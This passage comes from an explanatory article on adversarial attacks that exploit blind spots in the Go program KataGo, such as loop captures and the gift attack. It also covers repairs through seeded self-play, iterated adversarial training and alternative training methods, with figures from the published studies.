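Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of cyclic positions from the original attack, but still vulnerable. Direct connections across the board may therefore make loops easier to judge but not be enough to remove the error. Positions from an old attack are also an easier test than a new attack trained against the hybrid.

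KataGo has since adopted transformers. In May 2026, KataGo's release notes listed experimental support for training them, but the playing program could not yet run them. By August, the analysis service AI Sensei was using one. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports much stronger analysis with the same number of playouts and fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

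Those claims are about ordinary games, and the announcement does not mention loops. No published test seems to have tried the cyclic attack on KataGo's transformers. Such a test would be useful to anyone who relies on the program, but it would provide little evidence about the effect of the architecture. KataGo's networks of different designs have trained on the same self-play data, which has included cyclic positions since December 2022. If the transformers use that data too, a good result could come from the positions, the architecture or both. To separate these effects, a tester would have to train a transformer and a convolutional network of similar strength on identical data without the added cyclic positions, then attack each with a newly trained adversary.

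### Rarity, a shortcut, or both

With convolution ruled out as a necessary cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining one. An agent that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits may explore too little to correct a method of judging groups that fails on loops. Some direct evidence supports this explanation, which is another case of the coverage problem. KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from cyclic positions. About two months later, Wu reported that the network's predictions for many of these positions had shifted dramatically. He inferred that such positions had previously occurred in a much smaller share of games.

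The transformer's loss to Li supports the same conclusion. KataGo was also once weak in the Flying Dagger, and its developers added hand-made positions to its training to correct this. The transformer was trained without those positions, and the weakness returned. The missing positions are the simplest explanation, although one game is weak evidence.

Rarity alone, however, doesn't explain the results of the minimal edits. A large ring with one stone of the wrong colour is about as unusual as a complete ring, but KataGo judges it far more accurately. If the network performed badly on all unfamiliar positions, it should get both wrong. The difference suggests that it has learned a shortcut that works on strange shapes as long as they don't close into a loop. Such a shortcut also explains why separately trained programs make the same error and why the error is consistent enough for a person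 to exploit.

A shortcut alone doesn't fully explain the error either, because training would correct it if loops were common and the games punished the mistake. When the discussion with Wu raised whether to blame convolution or self-play, a commenter replied, "Why not both?" Similarly, the shortcut determines which positions the network gets wrong, and the rarity of those positions lets the error persist. It is still uncertain which shortcut the network uses, and loops can't account for every weakness, since a later adversary beat KataGo by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason.

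The cause of the error affects which positions a developer should add to the training data. More examples of any kind should help if loops are merely unfamiliar to the network, but if it relies on a shortcut, it could respond to a narrow set of examples by learning an exception for those particular loops. Wu's early results were mixed. He noted that the network was learning some of the many distinct tactical cases more slowly than others.

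## Repairing an agent by starting games from its weak positions

A developer who knows of a blind spot can start self-play games from positions that expose it. The program plays each game to the end, scores it by the rules and trains on the result, so nobody has to tell the network whether a ring of stones lives or dies. Tseng and colleagues call these seeded games, and KataGo's training included them before anyone attacked its rings.

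Even a small share of seeded games greatly improves coverage. In the earlier invented example, a class of positions made up one training position in 100,000, so the coverage ratio against an opponent who always reached it was 100,000. Now suppose that a share σ of the training positions comes from seeded games, all of them in this class. Its frequency rises from *p* to

$$p' = (1-\sigma)\,p + \sigma$$

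With σ = 0.0008, the new frequency is about 0.00081, and the ratio falls to about 1,235. But this calculation assumes that learning from one position in the class helps with all the others. If the class contains 1,000 kinds of position that the network must learn separately, each kind gets a thousandth of the new data.

### A famous problem and a complicated opening

KataGo's most intensive use of seeding was for a single Go problem, the 120th in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest ever composed. It includes a string of more than a dozen stones in atari, but the opponent will lose a larger fight by capturing the string at the wrong moment. In ordinary games a player can nearly always just capture such a string, so ordinary networks misjudge the position badly.

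In late 2019, Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week on 28 GPUs, starting from the strongest network of its 19-day run. He described the method on the blog of Jane Street:

- **Share of games.** About 70% of self-play games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games to preserve KataGo's general strength. Wu had begun with an even split but raised the share, partly because seeded games start on a half-filled board and so produce fewer training positions.
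- **Starting points.** About a sixth of the seeded games began from the problem itself. The others began from positions along human solutions and KataGo's own preferred lines.
- **Depth.** Variations branch, so most of the available positions come near the end, when little is left to decide. Wu weighted the choice so that each move number was about equally likely.
- **Komi.** He set komi close to the value that KataGo considered fair at the time. A single lost point could then change the winner, and the recorded result carried information about it.

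KataGo received no human evaluations or recommended moves. It rediscovered most of the surprising tactics in the human solutions, though it found one of the strangest moves only in the last few days. It also proposed new moves, which changed the expected result from a three-point win for Black to a win for White by one or two points. In some lines, however, KataGo still needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on the right move, and some of its estimates were far off.

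Seeding this heavily can weaken play elsewhere. KataGo published this network with a note that it was "probably weaker" in normal games, although Wu had not tested that. A later network provides clearer evidence. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, several months of training on varied 9×9 positions, including known blind spots, made the network up to 200 Elo points stronger on that board in some fast tests. But its judgement on 19×19 got worse, and it seemed to have forgotten some important opening sequences. According to the same notes, it probably also has new blind spots on 9×9.

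The Flying Dagger needed a lighter repair, because KataGo had to learn one corner sequence while staying strong at everything else. A reply in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* explains that only KataGo's larger networks were trained to correct their errors in this opening, and that the small ones could still play it very badly. Networks with fewer than 20 blocks predate all the blind-spot training.

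The same thread describes how KataGo usually got positions for this training. Wu looked for professional games in which the human had found a better move than KataGo's analysis, and he added broken ladders from professional play. Users also sent in examples. One who posted a misread ladder in *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021) was told that it might make a useful training sample.

### Adding loops to KataGo's training

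Professional games contain too few large loops for this method. Wu, posting as lightvector, explained that the adversary's games made it much easier to generate varied examples. In December 2022, KataGo began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Players online then found other configurations that KataGo misjudged. As Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

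The network learns such positions from the end of the game backwards:

1. In a position just before the ring's capture, the search reaches the capture, and the rules remove the stones.
2. The policy network learns the capturing move, and the value network learns that the ring is lost.
3. When a later network searches from a few moves earlier, it reaches positions that it now evaluates correctly. The search can therefore find the earlier moves of the plan, and training passes them on to the next network.

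In early 2023, Wu reported in the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that KataGo had improved mostly in positions close to the capture, and that the learning would need more networks to "propagate backward". He expected KataGo to remain quite exploitable by anyone who made the capture unavoidable much earlier.

In one position from the forum thread, the policy probability of the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. In another, which required a move inside a ring's large eye, one network found the move after roughly 5,000 visits and the next after roughly 500. Wu explained that about 21 earlier networks first had to learn the follow-up moves, such as which liberties to fill and where to play back after a capture. People picked these two positions to illustrate progress, so they don't measure the average improvement.

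The network also overcorrected. A post in the same thread presents test positions with loops that should live, where the owner's estimated chance of winning should be above 90%. The estimates were still "all over the place", and many had dropped partway through training. The post attributes this to the network having "over-learned" that loops die. If a developer starts training games mostly from positions with doomed loops, the network may replace "loops are safe" with "loops are dead", which is also wrong. Pairing each loop that lives with a nearly identical one that dies would guard against this, because neither rule could fit both results.

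### New attacks on the repaired networks

The repair worked against the original attack. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original cyclic-adversary. The 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions.

That test only replays an old attack. The results were very different for an adaptive attack, in which the adversary trains further against the repaired network. Wang and colleagues retrained the cyclic-adversary against the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks. In this table, the adversary's training includes any training inherited from earlier adversaries, and the last column compares that total with the training compute of the KataGo network.

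| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training (V100 GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 | 13% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
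| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 4,476 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 6% |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |

The 17.5% comes from only 40 games, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%.

An attacker who already has a working adversary needs much less compute than these totals. The continuous and big adversaries both started from the one trained against the May 2023 network. Excluding the compute used to train that one, the continuous adversary took 1,098 GPU-days and the big one only 293. Even counting from the original cyclic-adversary, the big one needed 1,448 GPU-days of retraining, about 8% of the 18,412 GPU-days that KataGo's training had used since loops entered its data. Most of those 18,412 GPU-days went to ordinary games.

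KataGo's developer had added positions from both the continuous and the gift adversary in February 2024, before the May 2024 network. The big adversary still did better against that network than the continuous adversary had done against the previous network. The two adversaries had different training curricula, and the big one may have found a better attack, so this result doesn't show that the extra positions made KataGo easier to beat.

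The repair did make KataGo harder to exploit. The original adversary won 72% of its games against the 2022 network even at 10 million visits, whereas the big adversary's win rate against the repaired network fell to 56% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on loops complicates the attack and may narrow the range of attacks that work. But the repaired network still lost these games at search levels far above the threshold for superhuman play.

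The new adversaries still captured loops, but of different kinds. The one trained against the May 2023 network moved the loop from the corner to the middle of a side. The continuous adversary put a "double cut" shape inside the loop, and the big adversary got KataGo to build a larger, oblong loop.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game that the big adversary won against KataGo at 65,536 visits. KataGo completed its ring at move 198, which made the loss unavoidable, but the capture came at move 233. In a game that the continuous adversary won at the same level of search, KataGo's last chance came at move 210 and the capture at move 217. The 35-move gap in the first game fits Wu's early warning that the network had learned least about positions far from the capture, though one game can't show that such gaps are typical.

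### Which attacks a person can repeat

Pelrine tried to repeat three of the new attacks by hand, all against the December 2023 network:

| Attack | KataGo's visits in his win | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 (no search) | Several at 256 and 512 visits |
| Continuous cyclic | 512 | More than 20 before he succeeded |
| Big cyclic | 4,096 | Two before he succeeded |

In the continuous attack, Pelrine could build and surround the ring, but KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. His last threat, at move 277, finally worked because it served two purposes. It threatened to cut off a valuable tail of stones attached to the ring, and it also filled the ring's liberties. KataGo let him take the tail. It could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere. Move 277 would have been natural even for a player who wasn't trying to capture the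 ring.

He found the big attack much easier to learn. He aimed for a large ring that had an eye, surrounded by groups with many liberties, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger further ahead. At move 142, KataGo made an eye for the ring, an odd move because larger points remained elsewhere and the ring could still escape. It may have detected some danger. It made its last mistake at move 232, when it could have forced a seki and gained unlimited time to capture another of the surrounding groups.

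That win is strong evidence that a person can still exploit a repaired network running at a superhuman level of search. It does not show that a person could beat the May 2024 network, because Pelrine used the December 2023 one to compare the difficulty of the three attacks.

### The gift attack

In the gift attack, an adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones in a position where KataGo could not take one back. This mistake is unrelated to loops. Tseng and colleagues started the adversary from an early version of the cyclic-adversary that did not yet attack loops, so that it would explore other strategies.

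The invented example below shows the shape. X is Black, the adversary, and O is White, KataGo.

```
1. Before      2. White adds   3. Black        4. White wants
   the gift       a stone         takes two       to retake

X X X O O      X X X O O       X X X O O       X X X O O
X . O . O      X O O . O       X . . X O       X . O . O
X X X O O      X X X O O       X X X O O       X X X O O
```

White's extra stone in the second diagram leaves two white stones sharing one liberty. Black fills it and captures both. If nothing else on the board has changed, positional superko forbids White from capturing Black's new stone, because that would recreate the first diagram. White must therefore play elsewhere, which gives Black time to secure an eye that can bring a dead group back to life.

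In one game against 512 visits, KataGo estimated its chances at 98% by move 24. The key moves came much later:

- **Moves 117 and 127.** The adversary invades KataGo's territory. With correct play, KataGo would eventually capture these stones.
- **Move 206.** KataGo offers two stones for the first time, and does so repeatedly over the following moves. At first, this costs it little.
- **Move 263.** The adversary makes an eye at the top. One more eye would save its whole group there.
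- **Move 344.** KataGo offers two stones next to this group, and the adversary takes them at move 345. Superko prevents the recapture, and move 347 gives the group its second eye.
- **Move 366.** KataGo makes the same mistake on the left side, where another group comes back to life. The adversary wins by 10.5 points.

KataGo's training included games with superko, and its network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids. In the example, however, the input can mark the forbidden move only after Black has captured, which is too late. Tseng and colleagues also point out that the gift would not help KataGo even without superko.

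Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The gift shape also occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. In the example above, if White had played the left-hand stone first and the middle one second, the position after the recapture would be new, so White could legally retake.

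Wu found that the network's raw outputs did not change when he changed the superko rule in these positions. This test is like a minimal edit, but it changes the rules instead of the board. A rule that forbids repetition only when the same player is to move would allow the recapture in the example, because it was White's turn before the gift and would be Black's turn after the recapture. A network that evaluated the position correctly would therefore give different outputs under the two rules.

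The mistake involves only two or three moves, which is probably why search corrects it more easily than it corrects errors about rings. This is consistent with Pelrine's failures at 256 and 512 visits, where he could set up the shapes but KataGo did not offer the stones. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the attacker must also balance the value of moves elsewhere, so that KataGo neither prefers another part of the board nor searches the local area deeply enough to see the problem.

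### Why a few examples don't cover all loops

When the cyclic repair began, a contributor to the forum thread hoped that Go would be easier to defend than image recognition. Image classifiers can learn to resist particular patterns of noise but remain vulnerable to slightly different ones. The attacks on KataGo fell into clear categories, such as passing and loops, so the network might learn each category well enough for search to handle the remaining cases, until no obvious weaknesses were left.

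Wu came to think that loops are a much larger category than they appear to be. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both. Ko fights, shared liberties and loops within loops add further cases. An adversary doesn't need to explore all of these, because it can keep using the first one that works. The kind of ring an adversary finds therefore indicates little about how many other kinds KataGo misjudges.

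Suppose that ten independent yes-or-no features determine how a fight over a ring should go, giving 1,024 combinations. KataGo received 407,608 new training games in one week of November 2026. If 0.3% of them (an assumed share) had started from positions with such rings, that would have been about 1,220 games, or little more than one per combination, so the network would have to learn principles that carry over from one combination to another.

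KataGo does seem to carry over some learning from one position to another. In the test positions from early 2023, its evaluations of many different loops rose and fell together, which suggests that the network was changing a few broad concepts as well as memorising cases. A later post in the same thread compares KataGo to an amateur who practises a type of problem and then doesn't meet it again for several hundred games. The amateur might fail to recognise it in a new setting but still solve the original problem. On this view, starting a larger share of games from weak positions could help, but could also weaken ordinary play somewhat.

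By March 2026, according to Wu, KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem remained unsolved. In an interview on the podcast All Things Go, which the Go teaching site Go Magic adapted as *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he said he still expected KataGo to fail on some particular combinations of features. People can often grasp the idea from a few examples, whereas networks seem to need examples across many variations. Each new attack on a repaired network had found a variation that the network still got wrong, which supports his view. Repeated rounds of attack and defence could supply more variations than a developer can construct by hand.

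### KataGo's training in 2026

KataGo's public training run was still active in November 2026. It had adopted a large network from outside contributors for self-play in April and switched to transformer networks in August. Seeded positions do not appear in the run's update log, and there seems to be no public figure for their current share. Wu confirmed in an interview that KataGo still used hand-added examples to deal with loops, but he gave no numbers.

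The May 2024 network appears to be the latest KataGo network with a published attack, so the 56% win rate at 65,536 visits is not an estimate for 2025 or 2026 networks. The published adversaries could be a starting point for testing a current network, but a low win rate for them would not show that the network is robust. The May 2023 network easily beat the original adversary, then lost almost half its games to a retrained one.

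## Repeating attack and defence, and changing how agents train

Fixing each weakness only after someone reports it leaves an agent open to the next attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to fix weaknesses in advance by repeatedly training an adversary and then training the victim to beat it, in the hope that the adversary would eventually run out of attacks.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The procedure, iterated adversarial training, started with the 2022 KataGo network, which predates the added loop positions, and the original cyclic-adversary. Each of the nine rounds had two halves:

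1. The victim continued its training. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Training stopped when its win rate against the adversary levelled off.
2. The adversary then continued its own training against a frozen copy of the new victim, which used more search as the adversary improved. Training stopped when the adversary won most games at a chosen level of search, or when it had used up its compute budget.

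KataGo's own seeding uses a much smaller share of games and needs people to supply positions. Playing whole games against an adversary requires no knowledge of Go, but the victim learns less from each game.

The 18% was a compromise. The victim trains only on its own moves, so a game against the adversary yields half as much data as a self-play game, and these games made up about 10% of the training data. In trial runs, shares of 20% or more often made the network much weaker at ordinary Go, and shares of 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

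The stopping rules were loose in practice. The first victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, but Tseng and colleagues let it train for 61 in the hope of reaching 100%. They had no consistent rule for the adversaries, and the later ones faced much less search:

| Round | Victim's training (V100 GPU-days) | Adversary's training (V100 GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
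|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of games with 256 visits. It also beat the earlier adversaries, probably because games from all previous rounds stayed in its training data. But it rarely won 100% of games, even though the adversaries are weak players, and it remained vulnerable with only 4 visits.

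The defence left the final victim vulnerable to the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against. That adversary beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine adversaries attacked loops, but they varied the details. The first put a small living group inside the loop and got the victim to build a loop with an eye. The second used a very large inner group. The seventh and eighth set up ko fights inside the loop, and the ninth used a small diamond of stones that the victim enclosed in a square. A person would find these attacks about equally easy to stop. Against the ninth, for example, the victim could capture the inner group before losing the loop. The victims had to learn many of the variations separately, which fits Wu's view that networks need examples of each.

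Training against some attacks gave the victims some protection against another. The "continuous" adversary, which had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, played no part in the nine rounds. Successive victims became steadily better at beating it over the first four rounds, but later victims did not improve further.

Weak adversaries may be one reason. From the sixth round on, Tseng and colleagues no longer expected to reach high levels of search and usually gave each adversary a fixed amount of training. The victims of rounds seven and nine therefore trained against adversaries that had faced opponents using at most 16 visits of search in their latest round. It is unclear how much a victim can learn from such adversaries.

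The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly even against the victims they had trained on, probably because they had got stuck refining a poor version of the attack. Those victims were still vulnerable, as the ninth adversary later beat every victim in the series, even at 4,096 visits.

### Two attacks trained separately

The ninth adversary descended from the other eight, so it had adapted to each version of the victim in turn. To simulate an outside attacker, who would probably have access only to the final version, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against that version alone. The **atari-adversary** began as an early version of the cyclic-adversary that did not yet attack loops, and the **stall-adversary** began as the finished cyclic-adversary.

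| Opponent of the final victim | Victim's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari-adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari-adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stall-adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stall-adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

In calculating these shares, Tseng and colleagues include the compute spent on the earlier adversaries in the victim's total, because the victim needed those adversaries for its training. If they counted only the victim's own training, the ninth adversary's share would be 33% and the atari-adversary's about 6%.

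The atari-adversary still learned to attack loops, but in an unusual way that uses a shape called a bamboo joint:

```
X . X
X . X
```

White cannot normally separate the two pairs of black stones, because if White plays on one of the points between them, Black plays on the other. The adversary gets the victim to build a loop containing several of these joints, and leaves many of its own stones in atari nearby. It then threatens to cut a joint. The victim should capture some of the stones in atari, but it connects the joint instead. This fills the loop's last safe liberty, and the adversary captures the whole loop.

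The stall-adversary starts the game by passing several times. When it plays Black, this should lose immediately, because White could also pass and win on komi. A KataGo setting stopped the victim from passing in reply, and without that setting the attack fails when the adversary plays Black. The 91% therefore depends partly on the test conditions, though Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have led to some other attack on loops.

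Both adversaries use 600 visits per move, slightly more than the victim's 512, but the extra search does not explain their wins. The atari-adversary won 13% of games with no search, and the stall-adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

The sharp drop at 4,096 visits is a partial success for the defence. With that much search, the 2022 network had lost nearly every game to the original cyclic-adversary. The repaired network overcame both new attacks with eight times as much search, so a user could get real protection by letting it search more. Tseng and colleagues judge how well search helps by comparing an attack with a baseline in which the victim plays a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If the victim's win rate rises about as fast with extra search against an adversary as it does against the copy, search is correcting the weakness efficiently. The victim did fairly well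 by this measure against the atari-adversary, but not against the ninth adversary.

The two failures at 4,096 visits don't prove that the network is safe at that level of search. The atari-adversary's progress had levelled off by the end of training, but the original cyclic-adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against high levels of search. The ninth adversary shows that such a strategy exists for this victim too. That adversary trained against no more than 512 visits in the final round, the same limit as the other two.

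Nobody can yet predict which attacks will still work when the victim uses more search. Tseng and colleagues considered whether it helps to start from an adversary that already beats a strong victim, as the ninth adversary did. The stall-adversary also started that way, but it failed at high levels of search. In another run, an adversary that started as a copy of the 2022 network made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps.

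### What the defence cost

Training the nine victims took 282 GPU-days, about 1.3% of what the 2022 network had already used. Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the victims. Teaching a network to beat a known attack takes much less compute than finding the next one.

At this ratio, a defender can respond to each attack with much less compute than the attack took. But a defender who wants to be ready in advance also has to spend compute finding the attacks, while an attacker only needs one that works. Training the first eight adversaries and all nine victims took about 4,400 GPU-days. Retraining the cyclic-adversary into the stall-adversary then took 211, about 5% of that, and was enough to win 91% of games at 512 visits.

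It is also unclear how much harder the nine rounds made it to find a first successful attack. *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary for general readers, states that attacks on the defended networks needed more training compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. That is true at high levels of search, but at 256 visits the atari-adversary was winning more than 60% of its games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary reached that rate against the 2022 network. The comparison is not exact, because the newer adversary trained on a larger share of full-size boards and several other settings had changed.

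The victim also became weaker in ordinary play. In direct games with 4,096 visits on each side, the undefended 2022 network beat the final victim 66% of the time. Tseng and colleagues put the loss at 107 Elo points, which leaves the victim at about 5,017, still more than 1,000 points above the best human. This loss is small for someone who mainly wants protection against attacks, but it would be serious for KataGo's developers, whose users mostly want the best analysis of normal games.

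Tseng and colleagues see two ways to improve on this result. The first is to train attacks with much less compute, so that the victim can face many more of them. For this they suggest latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal values directly instead of searching for a real game that causes the same failure. The second is to have the victim learn more from each attack. They also mention defences that keep updating the agent while attackers probe it.

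### Starting games from more positions

Other training methods try to prevent blind spots from forming, without waiting for an attack. One group of methods varies where self-play games begin.

Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit keeps an archive of positions. Each self-play game begins from either the empty board or a position drawn at random from the archive. In one version, the archive contains positions from earlier games. In another, it also includes positions that the search examined but that never came up in a game. The second version could help with the problem Coulom described, because its archive includes positions that follow moves the agent considered and rejected.

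Trudeau and Bowling tested the method in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. The agent visited more distinct positions overall than ordinary AlphaZero, especially late in the game. Its games were shorter, so it got about twice as many independent results from the same number of positions. In 9×9 Go, its average value error was 0.21 to 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero, even in games that began from the empty board. At the end of training, it won 64% to 67% of its games against AlphaZero.

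The advantage shrank as training went on, probably because a strong agent already plays most of the archived positions well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, therefore restart games from positions that the agent has misjudged. They define the regret of the position at move *t* as

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\left(V(s_i) - z\right)^2$$

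*V(s*<sub>i</sub>*)* is the search's value for the move it chose at move *i*, *z* is the result of the game and *T* is the last move. Regret is high if the program was wrong about the result for much of the remaining game. An extra part of the network learns to pick out high-regret positions, including ones that appeared only in the search. The program stores those with the highest regret and starts half its games from them. As it learns to play a position correctly, the regret falls and the program returns to that position less often.

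Averaged over 9×9 Go, Othello and Hex, the method was 77 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero and 89 points stronger than Go-Exploit. Its gain on an already strong network is more relevant to blind spots. Tsai and colleagues continued training a 9×9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. Further training with the regret-based method raised this to 78.2%, while ordinary AlphaZero training left it at about 70% and Go-Exploit at about 69%.

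Regret can reveal an error only if self-play sometimes punishes it. If neither copy of the program ever finds the one move that kills a large group, the results agree with the program's estimates and the regret is close to zero. If one copy finds the move in 1% of games, those games will have high regret as long as the program's estimates don't reflect the danger until late. The method can then return to the position many times, so the program could train regularly on a mistake that self-play rarely exposes. This would help with loops if self-play occasionally captured one.

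Nobody seems to have tested this with a trained adversary. Both papers evaluate their agents mainly by ordinary matches, which a program with a blind spot can win. Their Go experiments also use smaller boards than any on which the original cyclic adversary succeeded. Tseng and colleagues recommend boards of at least 13×13 for anyone who cannot study attacks on the full board. Tsai and colleagues mention 19×19 Go only as a possible next step.

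### Playing against more kinds of opponent

Starting from a dangerous position helps little if neither player knows how to exploit it, so a second group of methods trains the agent against a varied population of opponents. Cui and Du's theorem supports this approach because it requires data on good play against every strategy an opponent might use.

Czempin and Gleave (2022) used a simple version of repeated attack and defence in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. One main agent trains against *n* opponents that share the same design and goal and differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between improving the opponents against a fixed main agent and improving the main agent against all the fixed opponents. They then attacked each finished agent with newly trained adversaries.

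Experiments tested this in two small games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by ordinary self-play were easy to exploit, and an adversary needed on average less than 60% as much training as its victim to get ahead. Training agents against 20 to 80 opponents meant that an adversary needed more training, and larger populations tended to help more. In Simple Push, where one player tries to work out which of two landmarks the other is defending, training against a population also helped, but using more than two opponents brought no significant further gain.

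Training with *n* opponents takes *n* + 1 times as much compute as self-play, because every opponent trains for as long as the main agent. With 20 opponents, repeating the 2022 KataGo network's training would take about 455,000 V100 GPU-days. Opponents that differ only in their starting weights might also play alike. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo all trained separately and still made the same mistake with loops.

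AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, deals with the second problem by giving its opponents different objectives. In its league, a large population of agents play one another, and some train specifically to find weaknesses in the others. A Go league could include agents trained only to beat the current main agent, much like the cyclic adversary. AlphaStar reached the level of the game's top-ranked human players, which shows its ordinary strength but not how a newly trained adversary would have done against it.

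Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the opponents more systematically:

1. Keep a pool of strategies and record how each one does against the others.
2. Calculate a good mixture of the strategies in the pool, for example one that no other mixture of them can beat.
3. Train a new agent to be an approximate best response to that mixture, add it to the pool and repeat.

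PSRO resembles fictitious play, but it can weight the strategies in the pool unequally. The nine rounds of attack and defence were a crude version of this, with a fixed mixture of 82% self-play and 18% games against the latest adversary. All nine adversaries also came from one that already attacked loops, which may be why they never found a different kind of weakness. PSRO would find more kinds only if its new agents explored widely enough, and each best response takes a lot of compute. If each took as much as the original cyclic-adversary, 20 of them would take about 44,000 GPU-days, twice the latest estimate for training the 2022 network from start to finish.

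Training may also need to vary opponents and starting situations together. Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, a method that keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a separate store of environments in which the agent does badly against it. The hardest combination may not include the opponent or the environment that is hardest on average. In Go, for example, a half-finished loop is fatal only against an opponent that knows how to surround it. Samvelyan tested MAESTRO in Laser Tag and a car-racing game, where agents trained with it did better in head-to-head games than agents trained with the comparison methods.

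### Training towards an equilibrium

A third approach changes the learning rule so that self-play settles near a Nash equilibrium instead of cycling between strategies. Perolat and colleagues used it in 2022 for DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego's game tree is 10<sup>175</sup> times larger than Go's, so the size of Go's game tree alone does not rule the method out. They suggest that DeepNash or PSRO might automatically discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train agents to resist them, but they did not test either method.

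The closest recent test in Go is Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, KLENT, is a relative of DeepNash's and uses no search during training. At each position *s*, it replaces the old policy π with

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) + \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\alpha + \beta}\right)$$

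*Q(s, a)* is the estimated result after move *a*. The constant β keeps the new policy close to the old one, and α rewards the agent for spreading its choices over many moves.

The effect is easiest to see in matching pennies, where each player picks heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. When α and β are both zero, the players keep adjusting to each other's latest strategy and never settle. Ota and colleagues prove that players who start close enough to the stable point converge on it whenever α(α + 2β) is greater than 1. In their simulations with β = 1, the policies converged when α was 0.5, which makes the expression 1.25, but kept oscillating when α was 0.3, which makes it 0.69.

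They also prove that the full method converges in games of limited length. The resulting policy chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/α) and approaches a Nash equilibrium as α shrinks towards zero.

This rule keeps every move possible, but some become extremely unlikely. The experiments used α = 0.03. At that setting, a move whose estimated value is 0.1 below the best move's gets about 4% of the best move's probability, and a move 0.5 below gets less than one ten-millionth. A good move that the network badly underrates would therefore almost never occur in training.

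The rule might be more useful to the side attacking a ring. If the network rates White as lost whatever it plays, all of White's moves have nearly the same value and the policy spreads out over them. With 200 legal moves, White would then find one particular move about once in 200 tries and two particular moves in a row about once in 40,000, and surrounding a large ring takes far more than two moves.

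On average over five board games, KLENT needed 75 million simulated moves to win half its games against a set of reference opponents, while the best comparison method needed 300 million. In full-size Go, it learned about as fast as AlphaZero. But Ota and colleagues measure win rates and efficiency, not how much a trained adversary could gain against it. They also caution that their results don't show how KLENT would compare with AlphaZero given unlimited computing power.

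No one seems to have used a trained adversary to attack a superhuman full-size Go agent produced by any of these methods. The best evidence that a different training scheme reduces exploitability comes from Laser Tag and Simple Push.

### A checklist for judging a repair

A developer who claims to have fixed a blind spot, whether with added positions, repeated attacks or a new training method, should be able to report the results of five tests:

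1. **Adaptive attack.** Retrain the best existing adversary against the repaired network, and record how much compute this takes. If the attack stalls, try another curriculum before giving the repair the credit.
2. **Fresh initialisation.** Train at least one more adversary from random weights or from a version that had not yet found the known weakness. A retrained adversary tends to keep its old plan, whereas the gift attack came from an early version of the cyclic-adversary.
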